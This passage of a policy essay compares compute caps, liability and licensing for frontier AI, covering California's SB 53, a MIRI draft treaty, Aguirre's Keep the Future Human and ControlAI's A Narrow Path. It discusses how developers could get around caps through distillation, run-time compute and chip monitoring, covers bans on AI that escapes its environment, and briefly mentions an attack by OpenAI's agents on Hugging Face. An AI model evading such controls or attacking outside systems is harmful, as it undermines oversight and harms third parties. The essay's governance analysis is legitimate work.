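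Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists contents of the transparency reports such as the model's release date, its supported languages and a way for the public to contact the developer. A company can meet duties like these for a tiny fraction of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, so they add little to K, the extra cost of compliance in the firm's test.

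SB 53 does, however, address one weakness of compute as a measure, which is that it doesn't distinguish general models from narrow ones. Orrick explains that the law covers a model only if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law would therefore exclude a weather model of any size. It would also exclude a general agent trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because it requires both generality and scale.

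### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would cap compute. It would start with the United States and China, which would run it jointly, and would eventually cover as many countries as possible.

| Training compute | Treatment of a new model |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, inspection and approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions |

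If a hospital group wanted to train a scan-reading model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, its government would first give an international technical body the training code, training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The run could start once both had agreed in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also decide in advance to approve medical models in normal cases.

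The treaty would limit additional training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so developers could not avoid the cap by starting from one of them. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were free to download, so governments could not realistically take them all back.

To enforce these limits, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. The clusters could remain privately owned. Inspectors would monitor them with cameras, power meters and checks on network traffic. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between the chips could allow a company to serve customers while preventing it from training large models.

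The figure of 16 fits the compute limits. At half of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Lee (2025) calculates that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. If each run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that site could pass the treaty's cap in less than two hours, so even daily inspections would come too late.

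Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s from signs such as electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also propose rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites within 24 hours.

A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The treaty would let both countries keep gathering intelligence on each other, but satellites and informants are poor substitutes for inspecting a site in person.

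If a country broke the rules, the others could start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting its AI development. They would also refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. A firm could therefore lose its chips and its data centre, which makes the penalty F much larger than a fine.

The draft treaty would also need government support. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so the United States would have little reason to stop alone. They acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026).

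### The largest training runs

In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, which had been released a year earlier and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Limit | FLOP | Grok 4's compute compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, inspection | 10^22 | 50,000 times |
| EU, indicative test for general-purpose models | 10^23 | 5,000 times |
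| Draft treaty, cap | 10^24 | 500 times |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 50 times |
| Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and RAISE | 10^26 | 5 times |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | 10^27 | Half |

Developers have probably done larger training runs since Grok 4's release, because Epoch AI finds that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for the 17 months after the release, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times Aguirre's cap. No developer has confirmed a run that large.

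The draft treaty would set a much lower cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so even a relatively cheap model of that year would have exceeded the cap.

### How a fixed cap loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a cap C has to fall to

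C / r^t

after t years to keep out the same abilities. One common value for r is 2.5, which comes from image recognition. At that rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP must fall to about 10^25 after five years, because 2.5^5 is about 98.

Language models provide better evidence about general agents. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.88-fold a year.

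Scher and colleagues use an older and higher estimate for language models, threefold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What a 10^27 cap must become after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88-fold | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 2.5-fold | Image recognition | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Language models, older estimate | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | Invented case in which progress is twice as fast | 1.7 × 10^22 |

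The newest estimate is probably too low for a cap near 10^27, because Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and many improvements help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Davidson's hypothetical example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A low cap might therefore weaken more slowly than a high one, since developers could not train the large models that benefit most.

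Even so, the treaty's limits would not stay effective for long without further measures. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match one of 10^24 today in about 4.2 years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then spend a week training a model as capable as those the treaty had banned, without telling anyone.

Scher and colleagues would slow this down by banning research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But data accounted for about two thirds, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Patel and Han measured. It may be easier to stop a laboratory from testing a new training method than to stop thousands of people from collecting and cleaning better text.

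A legislature could instead lower the cap every year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 provides for annual updates to its definitions. But each reduction in a cap would forbid companies from training new models of a size that was legal the year before, so the industry would have a new reason to fight it every year.

### The acceleration in 2026

Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, may have become much faster in 2026. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

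Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so the sharp fall does not show that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sharp fall could be a one-off. A compute cap would have prevented only the part of it that came from larger runs, not the part due to better methods.

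However, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of AI capability have stayed on trend. METR suggests that the measures diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output. Until developers publish the compute behind each model, a regulator can't tell how quickly a cap is becoming less effective. In the table's ninefold case, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall almost to the level at which the treaty's inspections begin.

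OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing limits partly on loss. A company would not train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor them well enough. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. But loss also has limitations as a measure, some of which apply to compute too.

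### Gains after pretraining

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as solving problems and writing programs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

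Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on how low a model's loss could go, set slightly below GPT-4's, would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that period, including models far better at working as agents.

A compute limit can count reinforcement learning, as those in SB 53 and the draft treaty do. Developers could still respond to a cap by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning wherever it added more ability per FLOP. That would be a problem for a narrow-AI equilibrium, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to carry out long tasks with tools.

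Distillation is harder to include. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model can acquire similar abilities with much less compute. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP and the small one takes 5 × 10^23, only the second figure counts towards the small model's total. New York's original rule for distilled models would not have covered this small model, because it applied only when the compute cost more than $5 million, and 5 × 10^23 FLOP costs far less. The final definition has no such rule. A worldwide cap would stop developers from training new large models to distill, but they could still distill existing ones.

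A cap on each run also leaves companies free to do many small experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, halving a laboratory's research compute would slow its progress by about 27 percent. Capping the size of individual training runs might speed up progress, because a company could use the chips it would have spent on one huge run for experiments instead. Tadepalli argues that the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

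### Compute at run time

A finished model also uses compute whenever it answers. As a rule of thumb, it needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's cap. A short answer of 1,000 tokens from that model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the user lets it work through a problem for 10 million tokens, trying several approaches and checking each one, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much, without adding to the training total.

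OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models showed that extra computation while a model is running can make it considerably more capable. A customer can also run thousands of copies at once. A cap on training therefore limits the model but not how much work a customer can get from it. Scher and colleagues see the trend toward more computation at runtime as a threat to their proposal, and Aguirre would add a separate cap on how fast a system may compute while running.

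Run-time limits would be more intrusive. Inspectors would have to distinguish a company serving short answers to a million customers from one running a few powerful agents for days, even though both might use the same chips and amount of electricity. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

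### Scale is not narrowness

Even a perfect count of compute would not show whether a model is narrow. Two invented models make this clear:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Under the 10^24 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 20 billion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| General agent | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

A cap on training compute could stop a narrow system and allow a general one. Suppose a weather model exceeds the cap because it has to be trained on detailed records of the whole atmosphere over many decades, even though it can only forecast the weather. An agent trained with less compute could fall under the cap and still write software, answer customers and book flights, though not as well as a larger one. Today's weather models are generally much smaller than the one in this example, but this could happen if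 forecasters gained as much from scale as developers of language models have.

Supporters of a cap can reply that the small agent hardly matters, because a low enough cap removes the most capable agents whatever their design, and those account for most of D, the extra profit that tempts firms away from narrow products. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If a cap kept agents at about that level, a client would lose money by trying one before hiring a freelancer, and many firms would keep making narrow products even without further rules.

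Capping training compute at 10^24 FLOP could sustain a narrow-AI equilibrium for some time. Grok 4's training used 500 times that much. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model of equal ability could be trained under the cap about 5.7 years after Grok 4's release, in early 2031. It would take almost ten years if efficiency grew 1.88-fold a year, and less than three if it grew ninefold. Gains from distillation and run-time compute would shorten all of these periods, while a ban on research could lengthen them.

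However, the treaty would allow companies to keep running the models they already have. This matters more now than it would have in 2025, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose to 41.3 percent over the past year. If the treaty took effect now, developers could no longer train better agents at that scale, but they could keep selling their current ones. A government that wanted a narrow-AI equilibrium would also have to withdraw those agents, and its businesses would lose tools they already depend on.

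### What a low cap would cost narrow AI

Many narrow products are adapted from general models, so a compute cap could make them more expensive. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, covering 1,000 tasks would cost $1.05 billion with an adapted general model. If a cap ruled that model out, separate narrow systems would cost $2 billion. The increase would be smaller if firms could adapt an older model or one under the cap, but those might perform less well.

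Makers of narrow AI would face other burdens too. The hospital group with its scan-reading model would need two foreign powers' inspectors to approve its code. A university with more than 16 H100s would have to put them in a declared facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, because better chips are easier to hide and make illegal training cheaper. Weather centres, carmakers and drug companies would miss out on the savings from those chips.

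To protect narrow uses, Scher and colleagues' draft encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, including self-driving cars and medical technology. An exempt model could exceed the cap.

The exemptions would require officials to decide which models are narrow, a judgement that compute limits were meant to make unnecessary. A carmaker might say that its driving model needs to understand road signs, spoken instructions and the behaviour of pedestrians, and train it on text and video from across the internet. The result could be a general model that can also drive. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the model for abilities other than driving.

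## Aguirre's combined proposal to keep AI a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes combining compute caps, liability and licences so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. A compute cap applies equally to a weather model and a general agent, and liability can't deter a firm whose extra profits exceed the damages. Aguirre is a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. The essay gives his own opinions, not the institute's official position.

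Aguirre wants to stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, at least until they can guarantee it is safe. Companies could still build tool AI, which is broader than narrow AI because it includes general models that only answer questions and general assistants of modest ability. The proposal could therefore succeed and still leave many general products on the market.

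### The three-property test

The heaviest duties apply to a system that is strong in three properties at once:

- **Autonomy:** it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

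Aguirre argues that people owe their effectiveness to this combination, so a machine that had it could replace them entirely. Autonomy also makes the other two properties harder to control. In a July 2025 interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, he said that a system that keeps returning to its user for feedback has to work at the user's speed. An autonomous one could work 50 times faster than a person, too fast for anyone to keep up.

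### Reports and caps

Developers would report the compute used to train and run any model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation, roughly the full speed of 1,000 H100 chips. They would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually add cryptographic proof of the totals.

Aguirre's method of counting compute would close the distillation loophole. In the earlier example, a developer spent 5 × 10^23 FLOP distilling a small model from one that took 10^26. Aguirre adds the two, so the small model counts as 1.005 × 10^26. But the count leaves out compute used to generate material that a person has since significantly changed, so a company could reduce its total by having staff rewrite the large model's answers. Rewriting millions of answers would be expensive.

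The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for operation. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person, so the operation cap would let it run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles, so the cap would have limited it to roughly human speed on those puzzles.

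The speed cap applies to all the computation behind a given output, including when several agents produce it together. If 1,000 agents each using 10^17 FLOP per second combined their work into one result, they would reach the cap. If they worked for separate customers, each would be far below it, so a company could still sell as many separate agents as it liked.

Controls built into AI chips would help enforce the caps. A large cluster would stop computing unless a remote authority regularly renewed its permission. The authority could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to a signal. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. If these controls worked, they would greatly raise p, the chance of catching a breach. Aguirre concedes that people would object on privacy grounds, and that within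 a country the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation.

### Liability and safe harbours

A developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would face strict, joint and several liability for any harm it caused. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. That could deter the managers of a start-up whose assets are too small for damages to matter.

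A developer would return to ordinary fault-based liability if its system qualified for one of five safe harbours:

- It used little compute. The threshold would be at least ten times below the caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP in training.
- It is weak, meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning that it can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.
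- It is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable.

For the first, the developer would only need credible estimates of its compute. For the others, it would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. Aguirre describes this as steering companies instead of commanding them, because they could still build the dangerous system if they accepted the liability risk. Since liability can fail to deter them, he would also let judges order a company to stop.

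### Licence tiers

The licences are stricter than the liability rules, because a developer can't simply pay and go ahead. Aguirre proposes five tiers:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
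| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The tier 4 ban would last until countries agreed to lift the cap. Developers of tier 2 models would need approval in every country where people could use the models, so moving their headquarters abroad wouldn't free them from the rules. Some narrow systems, such as one with expert knowledge of viruses, might belong in a higher tier because of their subject.

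### Five systems under the test

Aguirre's definitions give these results for five kinds of system:

| System | Autonomous | General | Expert-level | Tier | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | No | No | Yes | 1 | Fault-based |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Disputable | 1 or 2 | Existing rules |
| Passive general model with expert-level answers | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fault-based |
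| Weak personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Fault-based |
| Frontier agent of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | 3 or 4 | Strict |

AlphaFold's developer would have no duties before training but might need a safety case before release. By Aguirre's figures, the system used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so it would be far below every limit.

Self-driving cars are harder to place. In the interview, Aguirre called them autonomous but not very smart or general, which puts them in tier 1. But under his written definition, a system is intelligent if it matches experts at what it does best. A robotaxi that drives as well as a good human driver would meet that definition and move up to tier 2, so its maker would have to register before training and pass independent audits.

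The developers of the passive model and the personal assistant would also have to register, pass audits and get a safety case approved. The first would avoid strict liability because its model can't act, and the second because its assistant isn't very capable. If the second developer improved its assistant to expert level, the assistant would move to tier 3 and the developer would lose its safe harbour.

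The frontier agent's developer would need approval before training, and would then have to guarantee that the risk was limited. The developer might argue that the agent isn't at expert level, since even the best agent fails on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Officials could cite its programming ability in response. If its training used more than 10^27 FLOP, as the largest runs may now do, the agent would be illegal no matter how safe it was.

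### How the parts add up for a firm

Suppose a company would earn $3 billion a year more from a general agent than from a passive model. The agent causes $3 billion of harm a year, and victims recover 10 percent of that under fault-based liability or 80 percent under strict liability. Tier 3 adds $700 million a year in costs from tests, audits and delay.

| Rules | Extra damages | Extra compliance | Total |
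|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability and tier 3 | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Strict liability alone | $2.4 billion | None | $2.4 billion |
| Strict liability and tier 3 | $2.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.1 billion |

Only the last combination exceeds the $3 billion the company would gain. If better engineering halved the harm, the total would fall to $1.9 billion and the company would build the agent. Aguirre would accept that outcome, because he wants companies to hold back only until they can make such systems trustworthy and controllable.

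Tier 3 could amount to much more than a $700 million cost, however. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Suppose officials allow a 1 percent chance of major harm in a job of 1,000 steps. If the steps are equally risky and independent, each has to be safe about 99,999 times in 100,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need to test roughly 300,000 steps without a failure, and the tests would mean little if the agent behaved differently outside them.

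Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove such properties mathematically, but says they can currently do so only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until that changes, tier 3 could amount to a ban on capable general agents. The licensing requirement may deter firms from building these agents more than the liability rules do, because expecting a large profit would not entitle a firm to a licence.

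### Can a general model stay passive?

A company that wants to avoid tier 3 has to give up one of the three properties. Autonomy looks easiest, because the company could keep its general model and remove the tools, but a customer or a start-up could easily put them back.

Aguirre anticipates this by judging a system on what someone could easily make it do. That closes the loophole, but it may leave few models that count as passive. If a few days' programming can turn a chat model into an agent, the model isn't passive under his definition, and its developer would face strict liability and tier 3 even if it sold only a chatbot. The result would depend on how regulators interpreted "modest modification". A lenient reading would let firms sell the main component of a general agent as a tool, while a strict one would push them towards narrow or weak products.

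Aguirre also concedes that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable model may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He also suggests assembling products from separate components that people can monitor, none of which comes close to having all three properties. This approach resembles Drexler's services, and Aguirre expects compute limits to make it more competitive with single large models.

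All three approaches would make the product less useful for some customers, because a model that can't plan well programs poorly and an oracle that refuses questions about what to do gives poor advice. If officials accepted a rival's ordinary chat model as passive, a firm that had built one of these restricted products would lose sales to that rival, so the approaches depend on consistent enforcement.

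Joint liability would give a model's developer a reason to watch what its customers build, but the developer could hardly do this with a model that anyone can download. Aguirre would not exempt such models and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

### Who decides where the lines are

Safe harbours give companies a strong reason to argue that their products are narrow, weak or passive. A firm might describe an agent for accountants as narrow, although accounting can involve email, spreadsheets, contracts and code. Aguirre therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which stays under strict liability if it can't persuade an auditor.

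Aguirre would have groups of companies develop the definitions with campaigners and government agencies. That would bring in technical knowledge, but the companies would help write the terms that determine their own liability, and they could afford to send the most experts. Auditors chosen and paid by developers would have a similar conflict of interest.

The necessary tests may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to another plan for regulating advanced AI because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. Measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors are among the missing pieces, and Aguirre's upper tiers would need both. He proposes starting with liability because legislators could clarify it before detailed standards were ready, but his safe harbours need some standards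 from the beginning.

### The United States and China

Under Aguirre's plan for the caps, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't take similar steps. Within about a year, it would register large runs and require controls on chips. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the caps as training became more efficient.

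In the interview, Aguirre argued that the two powers don't have to trust each other or share ideals, but each has to conclude, for selfish reasons, that it couldn't control a superintelligent system. They would then want to stop everyone else from building one too, much as the United States and the Soviet Union supported the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that the plan fails if either power believes it can control such systems and use them to dominate the world, which he said was the case at the time. President Trump's rejection of cooperation with China on AI safety in October 2026 suggests that the situation hasn't improved.

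The argument from self-interest is also weaker for the general agents that companies sell today. A government might accept that nobody could control a superintelligence and still think it can control an agent that writes software. It would then have reason to agree to the caps but not to give up the agents. Aguirre would regulate those agents mainly through national liability and licences, so if only one country adopted his rules, it would bear the economic cost while its rivals kept the income.

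Aguirre replies that tools can supply most of what people want from AI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4-level models could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth without anything bigger. That forecast is far more optimistic about tools than RAND's model. Aguirre admits a "real cost", because cures for diseases would take longer to arrive.

Aguirre proposes that governments worried about security run a large public programme instead of a race. It would develop the chip controls, rewrite vulnerable software to be provably secure, and invest in AI for science. Better defences would reduce the damage a rival's agents could do, though they wouldn't replace the income from agents at home.

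### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, is a more centralised plan. ControlAI is a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti that campaigns against superintelligence. The plan has three phases: national laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions to keep rivalry from undermining those laws, and research into AI that people can control. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the 20-year figure is a "forcing function" that makes the planners check whether each measure would last that long.

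A follow-up brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes what a national regulator would do. It would issue three licences:

- a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP;
- a compute licence for data centres and cloud companies operating above 10^17 FLOP per second, a tenth of Aguirre's reporting threshold;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model.

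The application licence deals with the passive-model problem more directly than Aguirre's proposal does. A start-up that gave a chat model new abilities would need its own permission, while one that only changed the app's design would get automatic approval.

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a safety case, AI that can escape its environment, or AI that improves other AI. The ban on escape covers access to outside systems if the regulator considers that access unsafe, even when the owner has authorised it. A strict regulator could use this ban to cut general agents off from the internet, much as Pandit suggests for unsafe models in Europe.

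Readers of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong criticised its ban on AI that improves AI. One thought the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Its authors replied that it covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation instead of from human programmers. Another reader pointed out that this seems to include nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. One reader also objected that monitoring data centres doesn't stop training from becoming more efficient, a weakness the plan shares with other compute limits.

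In the podcast interview with Miotti, the host raised the danger of authoritarian control, since the plan needs institutions that can restrict what anyone on Earth may develop. Miotti answered that governments already, without becoming totalitarian, forbid people to build nuclear or biological weapons. Ordinary businesses have many more legitimate uses for general AI than for such weapons, which weakens the comparison.

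Aguirre says he would endorse *A Narrow Path* too, but thinks it would take even more political will because it would put all frontier development under one international body. Miotti had already proposed such a body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, in *Taking control* (2023), and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the consortium would develop any model above 10^24 FLOP. A single body would remove competition between private laboratories at the frontier, but it would also build the systems that a narrow-AI equilibrium is supposed to do without.

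### Critics and political support

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Jaron Lanier and the former US congressman Brad Carson endorse Aguirre's essay on its website, Keep the Future Human. Russell summarises Aguirre as arguing that people can get the enormous benefits they expect from artificial general intelligence without creating it.

Published criticism of the wider movement, and of individual measures such as strict liability, is easier to find than criticism of Aguirre's particular combination. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If so, an essay that describes superintelligence as imminent could attract investment to the companies it is meant to restrain. Aguirre's proposals would restrain those companies only if governments enacted the proposals.

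The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and Rhode Island's unsuccessful liability bill each resemble one part of Aguirre's proposal. Public pressure has concentrated on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit it.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that in under three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians from several parties backed the group's campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. They supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which commits them to much less than a compute cap or a licence that most general agents might fail to get. ControlAI has also drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States.

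## Whether restrictions last against commercial and political pressure

Aguirre's licences and caps would have to stay in force through several elections, while AI companies and rival countries grew richer. Governments have regulated AI for only a short time, and most of their rules were far milder than the ones he proposes. Since 2024 the EU and the United States have postponed or dropped several of those rules, mostly because officials came to think they were too burdensome.

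### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's rules for high-risk AI, such as programs that rank job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys.

European industry had spent a year asking for the EU's AI law to be delayed. In July 2025 the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, called for a two-year postponement. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of European CEOs call for postponement of EU's AI law* (2025) reports that they found the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and feared they would be less able to compete abroad. The US government and large technology firms also favoured a pause, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal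 from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission resisted at first, but by November it had proposed the delay. Seven technology companies, including ASML, SAP and Mistral AI, later warned that bureaucracy was causing Europe to lose its industry, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*.

The European Commission said that the new dates would help ensure that technical standards were ready before the rules applied. This is a fair point, since companies can't easily follow unfinished standards. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the adoption, also cites competitiveness and traces the effort to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. Campaigners opposed the changes, and Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called on the EU to safeguard the Act.

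The duties on general-purpose models survived the Omnibus, which left the August 2026 start of enforcement unchanged, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had asked for a pause on these duties too, until at least August 2028.

The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties but not its general-purpose duties, probably in part because the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and manufacturers all over Europe. The general-purpose duties affect only a few dozen developers, many of them American, and cost them little. The high-risk duties might have done more than any other part of the Act to keep general agents out of fields such as hiring, though the delay also spared narrow hiring programs.

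### A repeal and a veto in the United States

President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs lasted less than 15 months. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it as an obstacle to innovation, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025, which took only his signature. The repeal followed a change of president, and nobody had shown that the risks were smaller than Biden thought.

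California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, mostly arguing that it would slow innovation and drive developers away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

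A year later, Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which relies on transparency. It may not cover the kind of event that worries its supporters. A company has to report an incident only if it caused death or injury, led to a catastrophe or materially increased the risk of one. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which also includes guidance on the Californian law, concludes that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face probably did not qualify.

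### The attempts to override state laws

The White House and many Republicans in Congress want to stop states from regulating AI. They argue that up to fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again to preempt state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

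The administration then tried to do it without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps:

- In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
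- In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to block state AI regulations. Many states have ignored the federal warnings, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were regulating AI more six months after Trump's order than before it.

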